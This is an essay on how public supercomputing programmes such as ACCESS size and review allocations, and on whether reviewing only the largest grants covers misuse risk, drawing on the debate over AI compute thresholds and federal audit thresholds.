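# Reviewing only the largest grants of public computing time: how allocations are distributed and how much risk that covers

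## How public computing programmes grant time and review requests

Public computing programmes give researchers free time on supercomputers and other large machines that governments have paid for. Researchers apply for this time, and if the application passes review, the project can use a certain amount of computing over a set period. Most grants are small, but a few very large ones account for most of the computing time awarded.

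A programme may worry that somebody will use its machines to do serious harm, for instance to help design a pathogen or to train an AI system that attacks other computers. Checking every application for such dangers takes effort, so a programme might ask whether it is enough to review only the few largest grants closely. That depends partly on how much of the computing time those grants hold, which anyone with the records can add up. It also depends on whether a grant's size has much to do with its danger, which is harder to determine.

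### Who asks for time, and how programmes count it

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government funder of research, pays for the ACCESS programme, which replaced XSEDE in September 2022. ACCESS's *Impact* reports 58,952 users with an allocation by June 2026. In an average month, more than 4,000 researchers run jobs for over 2,000 projects. Universities and supercomputing centres, not ACCESS, operate the machines, and these "resource providers" keep a say in who uses them.

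Under the allocation policies of ACCESS, almost any US-based researcher or teacher at graduate-student level or above can lead a project, in any field, with or without outside funding. The project leader, called the principal investigator (PI), is accountable for the project. Companies can also apply if they intend to publish the results. Undergraduates and researchers abroad cannot lead a project, but a PI can add them as users, so the people on a project may be quite different from the person who applied. Some projects run a science gateway, a website that lets many people submit jobs through one shared account. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, counted 17,577 users on a single gateway over 16 months.

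A successful PI receives an allocation, or grant, of computing time for a set period. Money from a research funder is separate and is better called a "funding award". The oldest unit of time is the core-hour, which is one processor core running for one hour. A GPU-hour is one hour on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for most AI work. Some centres count in node-hours, where a node is one whole computer within the larger machine. Many programmes also use a "service unit", historically about one core-hour, though its definition varies by machine, according to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*.

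Anyone sorting grants by size first has to account for differences in units. OLCF (2026), the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, announced 470,000 node-hours on its Frontier machine for an astrophysicist studying the gas between galaxies. That grant is far bigger than a small ACCESS grant with a similar number attached, because each node-hour covers every processor in the node. The British programme DiRAC publishes its grants in CPU-hours and GPU-hours, and its *project allocations* cautions that hours on its different services may not be directly comparable.

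ACCESS gives researchers credits, which they later exchange for time on whichever machine suits them (Boerner, Deems and colleagues, 2023, *ACCESS*). One credit is worth about one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, and a GPU-hour takes more credits because it delivers more computing. For statistics, White and colleagues use the ACCESS Credit Equivalent, which they define as one CPU-hour on Expanse, a machine in San Diego.

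Credits make grants comparable, but they measure what providers charge rather than how much computing a grant buys. Each provider sets its own exchange rate, and White and colleagues note that providers can vary the rate to manage demand, though their own statistics use the fixed base rate. If a provider with an idle GPU cluster halved the credits it charged per GPU-hour, the same grant would buy twice as many GPU-hours. A rule such as "review everything above three million credits" would then exempt grants of up to twice as many GPU-hours on that cluster.

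### One small request and one large one

ACCESS sorts requests into four tiers, each with its own ceiling and paperwork. ACCESS's *Project Types* gives the ceilings.

| Tier | Ceiling in credits | Main document | Check | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Abstract | Eligibility, and whether the machine suits the work | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Same as Explore | Any time |
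| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Merit review by panel members | Any time |
| Maximize | No programme-wide limit | Up to ten pages, plus performance data | Merit review at a panel meeting | Every six months |

A doctoral student in chemistry who wants to try out a simulation code can apply for an Explore grant with a short summary of the work, a CV, some keywords, and a signed letter in which an advisor promises to guide the project. No panel reviews the application. ACCESS confirms that the student is eligible and that the resources fit, usually within two weeks, and releases 200,000 credits, half the Explore maximum. That is enough to run about 23 processor cores for a year. The student then asks to exchange credits for time on a particular machine, and the provider can refuse if the work is a poor fit or the machine is too busy. The other 200,000 credits follow after a progress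 report of at most three pages. In its first year, ACCESS approved more than 93% of the 1,167 requests it received across all tiers.

If the work grows, the student can move up to Discover by writing one page about objectives and resource needs. Accelerate requires three pages and is the first level with outside readers, whom ACCESS (2022) described as members of a separate subcommittee of its volunteer review committee. They may approve the credits or recommend a Discover grant instead. A graduate student cannot lead an Accelerate project, so the advisor would have to take over.

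One funding award cannot draw more credits over its lifetime than the Accelerate ceiling. But a PI with several peer-reviewed funding awards may hold a separate project for each, so one person's total can be well above any single grant of computing time. White and colleagues found that the average number of allocations per PI stayed at or below 1.1 under XSEDE's stricter rules but began to climb once ACCESS started.

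Large requests take longer. A group that needs ten million core-hours on one machine must wait for the Maximize window, which next opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027. The panel meets on 8 March and computing starts on 1 April. The group writes up to ten pages, mostly on how it will use the time and how it arrived at the amount. It also submits up to five pages of measurements showing how well its code runs on that machine, and a CV for every lead researcher. It must also list the other computers it could use and explain why they are unsuitable.

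Experts in the field read the request, and then the whole panel discusses it and recommends an amount without considering how much time is available. If the recommendations add up to far more than the machines can supply, a formula reduces them, taking more from large requests than from small ones. The grant lasts a year, after which the group applies again.

Maximize awards are much larger. In one 2024 round, ACCESS (2024) awarded nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours and over 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects. The average project received nearly 18 million CPU-hours, enough to run roughly 2,000 cores all year, and more than 44,000 GPU-hours. If one CPU-hour counts as one credit, the average CPU time alone was about 44 times the Explore ceiling.

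These rules still hold in December 2026, though ACCESS's documents differ on page length at the Accelerate tier. The policy text specifies three to five pages, while the newer instructions and comparison table specify three. Bigger changes may be coming, and the ceilings in the table could be different by next summer. ACCESS's *2026-03-17* (2026), the notes of an executive council meeting, records that the planners of an autumn workshop expect to work on April 2027 and "whatever ACCESS transition will occur". ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026), the notes of a July meeting, reports that the allocations team was about to introduce a new framework for international users.

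Programmes say they sort requests into tiers to manage workload, and none of the thresholds described here reflects a judgement about when computing becomes dangerous. ACCESS describes its four tiers as a trade-off between the effort of applying, the effort of reviewing, speed, and the time available on the machines. XSEDE sent smaller requests to staff instead of the panel, and its reviewer manual (XSEDE, 2019) explains that the cut-off depended partly on how many requests the panel could review in a meeting. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) runs an annual competition only for requests above a minimum size and handles smaller ones through a rapid-access route. In 2024 it raised the minimum to 200 core-years, about 1.75 million core-hours, mainly to cut the number of applications.

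### Merit review and risk review

Merit review is a judgement of whether a project is sound and uses the machine well, while risk review considers whether the project or its users could cause serious harm. The largest grants already get a close look through the Maximize process, with its ten pages and expert panel, but the panel is judging merit rather than risk.

Reviewers consider whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned experiments are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project will use the machine efficiently. They also check that the request matches the project's funding award. ACCESS may reject a request that omits performance data or doesn't list the other computers available to the group. The scoring rubric is detailed enough to include whether the applicant added up the totals correctly, but it has no item on misuse.

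If a project already has peer-reviewed funding, the panel does not judge its science again and checks only that the computing serves the aims the funder approved. This is a further gap in the review, and it matters particularly for the largest projects. A well-funded biology group could therefore take an enormous request through ACCESS's most demanding process, and the reviewers would spend their time on replicates, parameter settings and scaling curves. The reviewers are specialists reading about work near their own, so one who noticed something alarming could presumably speak up. But they would have no criterion to score it under, and ACCESS did not recruit them to spot danger.

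This reflects the panels' original purpose, which was to ration scarce computing time, rather than an oversight. The XSEDE manual traces merit review back to the start of the NSF supercomputer centres in the mid-1980s and gives the aim of the whole process as maximising the scientific impact of the machines.

Some existing checks come closer to risk review. Since September 2025, ACCESS has required every PI and user to have an institutional email address that matches their stated employer, which excludes anyone using a Gmail account (*Important update*, 2025). Users must also have no ties to state sponsors of terrorism or to organisations on several US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties subject to export restrictions. PIs are responsible for ensuring that the people they add meet these conditions. Oak Ridge at one time went further. After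 scientific reviewers had approved a project, a separate export-control office examined it for sensitive or proprietary data, according to OLCF's archived page *Project Allocation Requests*.

The ACCESS checks apply equally to Explore and Maximize grants. They establish a person's identity and employer, so someone with a real university post and a harmful plan would pass them. Only the abstract and the proposal describe the project's purpose, and these are longer for larger requests. For an Explore grant, a risk reviewer would have about a paragraph to assess.

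### Measuring what a review covers

Suppose a programme makes ten grants totalling 25 million credits: one Maximize grant of 18 million, one Accelerate grant of 3 million, one Discover grant of 1.2 million, and seven Explore grants of 400,000 each.

The top share is the fraction of all computing time that the largest grants hold. It is 72% for the largest 10% of grants, which here is a single grant, and 84% for the largest 20%. The seven Explore grants make up 70% of the grants and together hold about 11% of the time.

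Sizes like these have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large items make up much of the total. Statisticians have a stricter definition, in which the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size increases. Ten grants are too few to test for that, but the looser sense is enough to explain why reviewing only the largest grants is attractive. If all ten grants had been 2.5 million credits each, reviewing one would have covered 10% of the time. The invented figure of 72% is plausible, since the top tenth of PIs in White and colleagues' data used a little under 80% of the computing.

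Coverage is the fraction of a total that is reviewed, so it depends on which total is used. If the programme reviews only its Maximize grant, it covers 10% of its grants and 72% of its computing time. A reviewer who cares about computing time would stop early, because the other grants add much less: 12 percentage points for the Accelerate grant, about 5 for the Discover grant, and 1.6 for each Explore grant.

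A programme worried about misuse cares about a third total, the expected harm from all its grants. Grant sizes alone do not determine how much of that harm a review covers. If expected harm is proportional to computing time, reviewing the one Maximize request also covers 72% of the harm. If every grant carries the same expected harm regardless of size, that review covers 10%, the same as reviewing one grant chosen at random.

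## The case for reviewing mainly the largest grants

If expected harm grows with computing time, a programme can cover most of the harm by reviewing a handful of grants. Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, made a version of this argument while the US government was planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR would give academics computing time and data for AI research. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) urged the task force designing it to require more review as a project receives more computing time.

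### More review as grants get bigger

Heim and Anderljung thought the interim report paid too little attention to the dangers of the AI systems that researchers might build. They wanted tiered access to computing, like the system the task force had already recommended for sensitive data.

Under this scheme, a project with a small grant would face few requirements or none. It might have to describe its plans and agree to a code of conduct, and NAIRR staff would spot-check that it was using the time as intended. A project with a very large grant would go through an extended review and accept conditions on how it published and used its model. It might also have to pay for an outside audit, or let a few dozen researchers try the model early and reward them for finding flaws. Some of these checks can happen only once a model exists, so the size of the grant would determine both how carefully the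 application was read and how closely NAIRR watched the project throughout.

Heim and Anderljung chose computing time as the trigger because AI models tend to perform better when developers train them with more of it. The quality of the training data matters too, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A more capable model has more uses, good and bad, so they treated capability as a rough guide to impact.

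They also considered reviewing projects by purpose. They were open to stricter rules in areas such as health care and biometric identification, but doubted that a stated purpose reveals much about how people will eventually use a model. They gave the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which somebody could repurpose to design toxic substances. But that example also counts against reviewing mainly the largest grants, because such tools don't need huge amounts of computing.

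Heim and Anderljung admitted that the thresholds would be hard to set. They suggested starting from some fraction of the computing used in the final training run of a leading model, and expected the right figure to differ by field. The best protein-folding models, for instance, need far less computing than the best language models. A single threshold would therefore be too high for biology or too low for language, so a programme would have to know a project's field before deciding whether its grant counted as large.

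Most of their comment is about a different proposal, to let academics use powerful models that others had already trained. This can be very cheap; they estimated that one study of anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing. Size tiers would not prevent misuse on that scale, so they proposed separate controls on the models themselves. Researchers would apply for access to the riskier models, and NAIRR would limit how they used them and monitor for suspicious activity.

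### The same reasoning with a much higher threshold

Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. The rules would apply to customers whose total computing reached roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million.

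A provider would verify the customer's identity and owners, keep records, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers who showed warning signs from a government list, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern. It would not look at customers' code or data. Egan and Heim conceded that this makes a customer's stated purpose hard to verify, and some cloud services are built so that the provider cannot see the work at all.

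The scheme's threshold is set high to keep costs down. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, and critics often call those rules burdensome. A threshold at the level of GPT-4 would affect only a few customers of a few large providers, all of whom could afford it.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that this would miss some dangers, because existing models that need much less computing already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks. But they thought monitoring everyone who trains a model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful, so they left smaller models to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known suspects. They were also open to light identity checks on all cloud customers, with full investigations only for the largest. ACCESS's employer checks already resemble these light checks.

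Probably no ACCESS grant would reach Egan and Heim's threshold. According to Heim and Anderljung, Google trained its PaLM language model on thousands of chips for more than 64 days. Even 2,000 chips running for 64 days would supply about 3 million chip-hours, roughly 70 times the GPU-hours that the average Maximize project received in ACCESS's 2024 round. GPT-4 cost more than twice the highest estimate for PaLM. The comparison is rough because chips differ, but a project at the threshold would probably have needed more GPU time than all 90 Maximize projects received together.

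If the worry is that models become dangerous above a certain amount of computing, the programme should review every grant above that amount, which could be many grants or none. Reviewing its ten largest grants whatever their size needs a different argument, for instance that harm rises steadily with computing time even at modest sizes. Heim and Anderljung's threshold, a fraction of a leading training run, is closer to this because it could be set low enough to catch some academic projects.

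The threshold would also have to change over time. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the computing used in training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would multiply it by eight to 64 over three years. A threshold left at the level of GPT-4 would cover more and more developers, and raising it would keep the number small. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revisit it regularly, and noted that better defences against misuse could justify raising it. A regulator may eventually have to choose between reviewing few projects and reviewing every project that could be dangerous.

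### What has to be true for this to work

The case for size-based review combines five claims:

- AI models become more capable with more training computing.
- More capable models have more impact, including more potential for harm.
- Whoever grants the computing knows how large a project is before it starts.
- Few projects are large enough to need review.
- Small users avoid delay.

A lot of evidence links computing to capability, but it concerns the training of AI models. The astrophysicist simulating gas between galaxies on Frontier has an enormous grant, and a larger one would produce a more detailed simulation rather than a more capable AI system. The argument therefore covers only the AI projects in a programme open to every field. Even for those, a grant's size is only a rough guide to the model's size, because researchers also use computing time for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate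 that a project's total computing is perhaps two to four times that of the final training run. A group could also use a large grant to train a hundred small models.

The step from capability to harm is also partly empirical, but it is much harder to check. Heim and Anderljung themselves wrote that a system's eventual impact depends on how people build it into larger systems. Critics of compute thresholds object to this step in particular, and allocation records can't settle the dispute because they don't include any measure of harm.

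Public programmes are better placed than cloud providers to know the size of a project in advance. ACCESS, for example, fixes the number of credits before a project runs its first job. A cloud customer can keep buying more time, so Egan and Heim suggested alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold, though they added that anyone who wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate for them ahead of time.

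The weak point of a size threshold is that people can split a large project into small ones. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking their transactions into smaller amounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same thing, possibly by spreading work across several providers. Providers could share information to detect this, though antitrust law may limit how much competitors can share. Splitting also has a technical drawback, since developers prefer to train on one large cluster of closely connected chips. Since one ACCESS researcher can legitimately hold several projects, a size rule there should count each person's total rather than each grant.

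Egan and Heim expected nearly all users to fall either far below the threshold or far above it, so its exact position would make little difference to the number of projects affected. This was a prediction about companies, and whether it also holds for academics can be checked against grant records. If grant sizes are spread more evenly, some grants will always fall just under the threshold, and small changes to it will add or remove many reviews. The number of reviews does look manageable at ACCESS, which made 90 Maximize awards in that 2024 round and has more than 2,000 active projects in an average month.

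Avoiding delay is probably the strongest practical argument for reviewing mainly the largest grants. Maximize applicants already wait two months between the deadline and the start of computing, so a risk reviewer could work during that time without delaying anyone. Explore applicants get their answer much faster, and an extra review could easily make them wait longer. The length of a review can be measured, but whether sparing thousands of small users that wait justifies the risk of missing a dangerous one is a value judgement.

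### A precedent in federal auditing

The US government already uses a size threshold to decide which recipients of federal money need a Single Audit. State and local governments, tribes, universities and other nonprofits must have one if they spend more than a set amount of federal money in a year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the amount and has raised it several times.

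OMB (1996) raised the audit threshold from $25,000 to $300,000. It rose again in 2003, to $500,000 (Gauthier, *Single audit changes*). OMB estimated in *Audits of States, Local Governments, and Non-Profit Organizations* that the second increase would exempt about 6,000 recipients and a further 0.5% of federal dollars from audit.

For the next increase, to $750,000, OMB estimated in *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2013) that audits would still cover 99.7% of the dollars and 87.1% of the recipients then subject to the rule. About 5,000 of 37,500 recipients would no longer need an audit. OMB argued that this would also improve oversight, because agencies could spend more time following up problems that involved larger sums. A computing programme could make the same argument, since a reviewer with 90 files can examine each one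 more closely than a reviewer with 2,000.

The Single Audit threshold is now $1 million for fiscal years starting on or after 1 October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. Some commenters on the proposal warned that the increase would weaken oversight, while others wanted the threshold higher still. OMB replied in its *Guidance for Federal Financial Assistance* (2024) that it had considered how many recipients would benefit, what auditors had concluded about them, and how much of their spending auditors had questioned. It also said the increase was the smallest so far in percentage terms and roughly matched inflation.

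Recipients below the threshold still face some oversight. Agencies must assess an applicant's risk before awarding money, and organisations that pass federal money on must monitor whoever receives it. OMB said in 2024 that an audit "is not a substitute for proper monitoring". Above the threshold, auditors have considered risk as well as size since the 1996 changes when choosing which of a recipient's programmes to test. Under the 1996 version of the rule, the chosen programmes had to cover at least half of the recipient's federal money, or a quarter if the recipient was low-risk. The threshold applies to a recipient's total yearly spending across all its federal awards, so splitting one large award into several small ones doesn't avoid an audit.

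The comparison with computing fails because a single audit looks at money already spent, and the government can often demand misspent money back. Nobody can take back a pathogen design, so a computing programme has more reason to review projects before they start.

The more serious problem is that auditors are trying to protect the money itself, whereas computing time is only a proxy for harm. A recipient that spends $600,000 of federal money can misspend at most $600,000. Even if the recipients released in 2013 had stolen every dollar they received, the loss would have been only 0.3% of the money previously covered. The size of a computing grant doesn't limit the harm in this way. The grants that a programme leaves unreviewed might hold 0.3% of its computing time and still account for most of the harm, if one of them went to somebody who needed only a few hundred GPU-hours to do something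 terrible.

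## The case that small grants are the larger gap

Suppose a programme has 100 large grants and 2,000 small ones, and every grant carries the same risk of serious harm. Reviewing all the large grants would cover about 5% of the expected harm, however much computing time they hold. Each large grant would have to be 20 times as dangerous as a small one for the large grants to account for half of the expected harm. The difference in risk may well be smaller than that if harm depends mostly on who uses the computing time and what they do with it.

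Nobody seems to have argued in print that small grants are the larger gap in reviewing public computing time. In their comment for GovAI, Heim and Anderljung wanted more review for larger grants. Ho and King (2022), in *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report*, recommended tiered review of NAIRR proposals and their ethics. The case for worrying about small grants draws on a debate about laws that regulate AI models according to the computing used to train them.

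### Hooker's critique and the replies

These laws count training compute in operations, the calculations that a chip performs. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but President Trump later revoked the order. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

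In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) predicted that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Much of her evidence was about how quickly small models were improving. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributed the improvement to better data and techniques that add little to training compute, such as letting a model look things up.

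Hooker also doubted that anyone could say where a threshold belongs. Researchers can predict fairly well how much more compute will improve a model's next-word predictions, but not which abilities the model will gain. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. At least one model had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, and it did not seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

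Hooker still wanted regulators to be selective, and proposed ranking models on an index of several risk measures and concentrating on the top 5–10%. A grant programme that followed this advice would still review a small minority of its grants, but would choose them differently. So the critique gives a reason to doubt ranking grants by size, but doesn't show that most of the danger is in small projects.

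In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It correlates imperfectly with a model's error rate, which correlates imperfectly with its capabilities, which correlate imperfectly with risk. But regulators can measure compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, and would base most restrictions on the results of that examination. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that without some threshold every developer would have to run expensive safety tests, which would hurt startups most.

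These replies are weaker when applied to grants. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, whereas a reviewer can read an Explore abstract in a few minutes. Heim and Koessler were also defending thresholds for general-purpose AI models. They were unsure whether thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, which need about a hundredth as much compute and are therefore accessible to many more people.

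Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that favours them, another that rejects them, and a third that would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm instead, but it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack.

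### Some dangerous work needs little computing

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) describes how researchers had a drug-discovery model search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. The model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives the most developed recent version of this argument. Puri, a researcher at RAND, simulated campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, basing their scale on real cases, and estimated that ten older data-centre chips could run any of them. Puri also measured some ordinary jobs, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing phone calls, and each took more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A programme therefore couldn't solve the problem by lowering its review threshold, because a threshold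 low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch most legitimate researchers.

Small grants carry most of the risk only if the gravest harms also need little computing and extra computing would not make them much worse. Puri accepts that drone swarms and mass surveillance become more dangerous with scale. The simulated campaigns were mostly fraud and propaganda, which are serious but far less harmful than a pandemic. Designing a pathogen might take little computing too, but Puri points out that making it would still require a laboratory.

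A team with a Maximize grant could also do any of this work with a small fraction of its computing time, so the argument gives no reason to think that a small grant is more dangerous than a large one. If small grants account for most of the risk, it is because there are so many of them.

### Adapting a model costs less than training one

Developers often publish a model's parameters, which lets anyone fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own material. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original training compute, though one large case reached 14%. Someone who could not train a capable model from scratch might therefore still be able to adapt one for a harmful purpose.

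One per cent of the computing used to train a leading model is still a lot by academic standards. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100, a common AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes nearly 90,000 GPU-hours, about twice what the average Maximize project received in 2024. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, 1% takes only about 900 GPU-hours. More than 200 models had reached 10²³ operations when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. The 1% figure is what developers typically use, and a narrow change to a model might need much less.

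This argument requires a published model that is already so close to being dangerous that adapting it with little compute would make it so. Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements after training would let a model match one several generations later. The best methods they knew of improved a model about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But published models keep improving, so someone with the same small grant can start from a better model each year.

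People can also get better results from a model by using more computing each time they run it. Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below a legal threshold as powerful as those above it. None of the threshold laws surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes duties based on this kind of use. Public grants don't have that loophole, because a project uses credits for running a model as well as for training it. Anyone who needed a lot of computing to run a model would have to ask for a larger grant.

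### Large grants go to people others have examined

An expert panel has already reviewed Maximize applicants, and many have also passed a research funder's review. A student with an Explore grant, by contrast, may be unknown to everyone involved except an advisor. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) describes a similar distinction for Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. The research funder NWO evaluates requests for large grants, while researchers can get small ones directly from SURF, which operates the machine.

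In the opening example, misuse by a large team would have to do 20 times as much damage as misuse by a small team for large grants to account for half the harm. If this scrutiny made large teams half as likely to misuse their grants, the damage would have to be 40 times as great.

But that assumes a good academic record is evidence of a person's intentions, and merit panels don't check for bad ones. They also see CVs only for the lead researchers, not for everyone who will use the grant. Expertise may even increase the risk, since an established biology group knows far more about how to do harm than a first-year student does. There seem to be no published figures on misuse by size of grant, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

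### A visible threshold tells people where to stay

ACCESS publishes its credit ceilings. If it announced a risk review for every grant above three million credits, anyone who wanted to avoid review would know to ask for less. They wouldn't even need to split their project across several grants if one small grant was enough.

Hooker similarly argued that a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biology models in Biden's order by keeping biological data below half of the training data, and that the model might be just as capable. Pistillo and colleagues mention a suggestion to also monitor computing below a threshold, to learn how people get around it.

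The argument that a review threshold pushes people into small grants assumes that they plan ahead, expect a review to catch them, and can manage with less computing. Heim and Koessler stress that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a threshold usually ends up with a worse model. Somebody who needs ten million core-hours can't do the same work with 400,000. So the people a threshold pushes into small grants are mostly those whose work would fit there anyway.

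Even so, setting a threshold could change the pattern of misuse it was based on. Suppose a programme found that half of past misuse involved large grants and began reviewing those. Some people planning misuse would then apply for small grants instead, and the reviews would cover less than half of later misuse.

### What people could do without a grant

Supporters of size-based review can accept much of this and still defend lenient standards for small grants. Refusing a grant prevents very little if the applicant could do the same work on a rented or privately owned machine.

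This reply is strong for small amounts of computing. Heim and Koessler assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, for a more advanced chip than the A100. At that price, 900 GPU-hours would cost about $1,600. Some work needs no rental. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel cites reports that recent published models are useful coding agents and can run on modest consumer hardware. Academics may also have a university cluster, where labs often get computing for years at a time. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, found that AI researchers prefer this to national machines that require approval for each project.

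A person planning serious harm might avoid a public programme anyway, because ACCESS checks who its users work for and nobody checks what people do on a computer at home.

The reply has limits, since some students can't afford even $1,600. A public programme also may not want to supply a dangerous project just because somebody else would, and if every provider reasoned that way, none would check its applicants. Besides refusing the grant, a reviewer who noticed a dangerous plan could alert the applicant's university, which might help even if the applicant then rented a machine.

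The same reasoning weakens the case for reviewing large grants, though by less. The GPU time of an average Maximize project would cost about $80,000 at $1.80 an hour, and the CPU time would cost extra. Most students couldn't afford that, but a company or a well-funded research group could. A hostile government probably has its own machines. Refusing a large grant does most to stop people who know how to use a very large amount of computing but can't afford it. It also hinders work that needs thousands of closely connected processors, which are harder to rent than the same number of separate chips.

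A programme should therefore consider the harm it can prevent as well as the harm that might happen on its machines. In the example of 100 large grants and 2,000 small ones, suppose that refusing a dangerous small project stops it 5% of the time, because the applicant can usually go elsewhere, and refusing a dangerous large one stops it 60% of the time. If all the grants are equally dangerous, the small ones still account for about 62% of the preventable harm. But each review of a large grant prevents 12 times as much harm as each review of a small one, so a programme that can do only 100 reviews should review only the large grants.

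## The case for choosing what to review by user, subject or chance

In the example of 100 large grants and 2,000 small ones, reviewing a large grant prevented 12 times as much harm as reviewing a small one, assuming the reviewer couldn't tell which small grants were more dangerous. A reviewer who could identify small grants more than 12 times as dangerous as the average small grant should review those first.

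A third view is therefore that programmes should choose what to review by looking for signs of danger in who the users are or what the project is about, rather than mainly by size. Where there are no useful signs, they can check some grants at random. US research agencies already choose what to scrutinise in some of these ways, although they are mostly worried about foreign governments.

### Checking who the users are

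ACCESS checks who its users are regardless of grant size. When it tightened its rules in 2025, it told researchers it was responding to Important Notice 149, which NSF had issued that July. Norton (2025) listed the notice's main changes: new deadlines for disclosing foreign money, compulsory research security training, a yearly certification about foreign recruitment programmes, and a ban on hosting Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres. None of these concerns computing accounts. NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), as updated in November, has no rule about users' email addresses either. So ACCESS either devised its rules on email and affiliation itself or took them from other NSF guidance.

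According to ACCESS, people who are retired or self-employed can no longer lead or join a project. If one user's email address doesn't match their employer, ACCESS refuses every new request from that user's project, including requests to extend it or to exchange credits for machine time. ACCESS has left existing grants in place, but it is closing the accounts of people associated with restricted organisations.

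ACCESS uses five restricted lists, including the Entity List and the list of state sponsors of terrorism. NSF also uses the other three, which *Getting to ‘Yes’* (Zhang, 2024) describes. They cover Chinese companies with ties to defence or surveillance technology, Chinese military companies, and research institutions in countries including China, Russia and Iran that the Defense Department thinks might pass on technology improperly.

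These checks can catch somebody who invents an employer, has none, or openly works for a listed organisation, but they miss a researcher with a genuine American university address who hides a second job at a listed institute, and a thief using a stolen university account. ACCESS relies on PIs to vouch for the people they add, and a PI may know little about a collaborator's student in another country and even less about the thousands of people who may use a science gateway.

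The lists also serve research security, which is a different purpose from risk review. Keiser (2025), then NSF's head of research security, defined it in *Research Security at NSF* as protecting research from misappropriation that harms national or economic security, from related breaches of research integrity, and from foreign government interference. Research security therefore covers a foreign military laboratory that copies an American design, but an American student who uses an Explore grant to design a toxin is a misuse problem, and that student's university won't be on any of the lists.

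Even a list drawn up with misuse in mind would mostly pick out innocent people, because identity is a weak signal of intent. Suppose ten of 50,000 users plan serious harm, and a warning sign applies to half of those ten and to 1% of everybody else. The sign would pick out about 505 people, 500 of them innocent. That is far too weak a signal to justify banning them all, but each would be about 50 times as likely to be dangerous as the average user, so a programme with time for 505 reviews would do well to review their applications. There seems to be no evidence, though, that any real warning sign works this well for misuse of public computing.

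In *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter of July 2026, NSF announced that it will bar senior people on the projects it funds from working with listed organisations on that research, holding posts at them, or taking research money from them. It plans to introduce the ban during fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Until now NSF has tried to manage such ties case by case, which it describes in the letter as insufficient. A ban takes less staff time than a review, but it treats a harmless joint paper and a serious leak in the same way.

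### Checking what the project is about

NSF's case-by-case approach is called TRUST, short for Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency. It looks at the subject of a proposal as well as the people behind it. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) sets it out as a decision tree with three branches:

- Do the senior researchers hold posts at restricted organisations or receive support from them?
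- Have they failed to disclose any posts or funding?
- Does the research have foreseeable national security applications?

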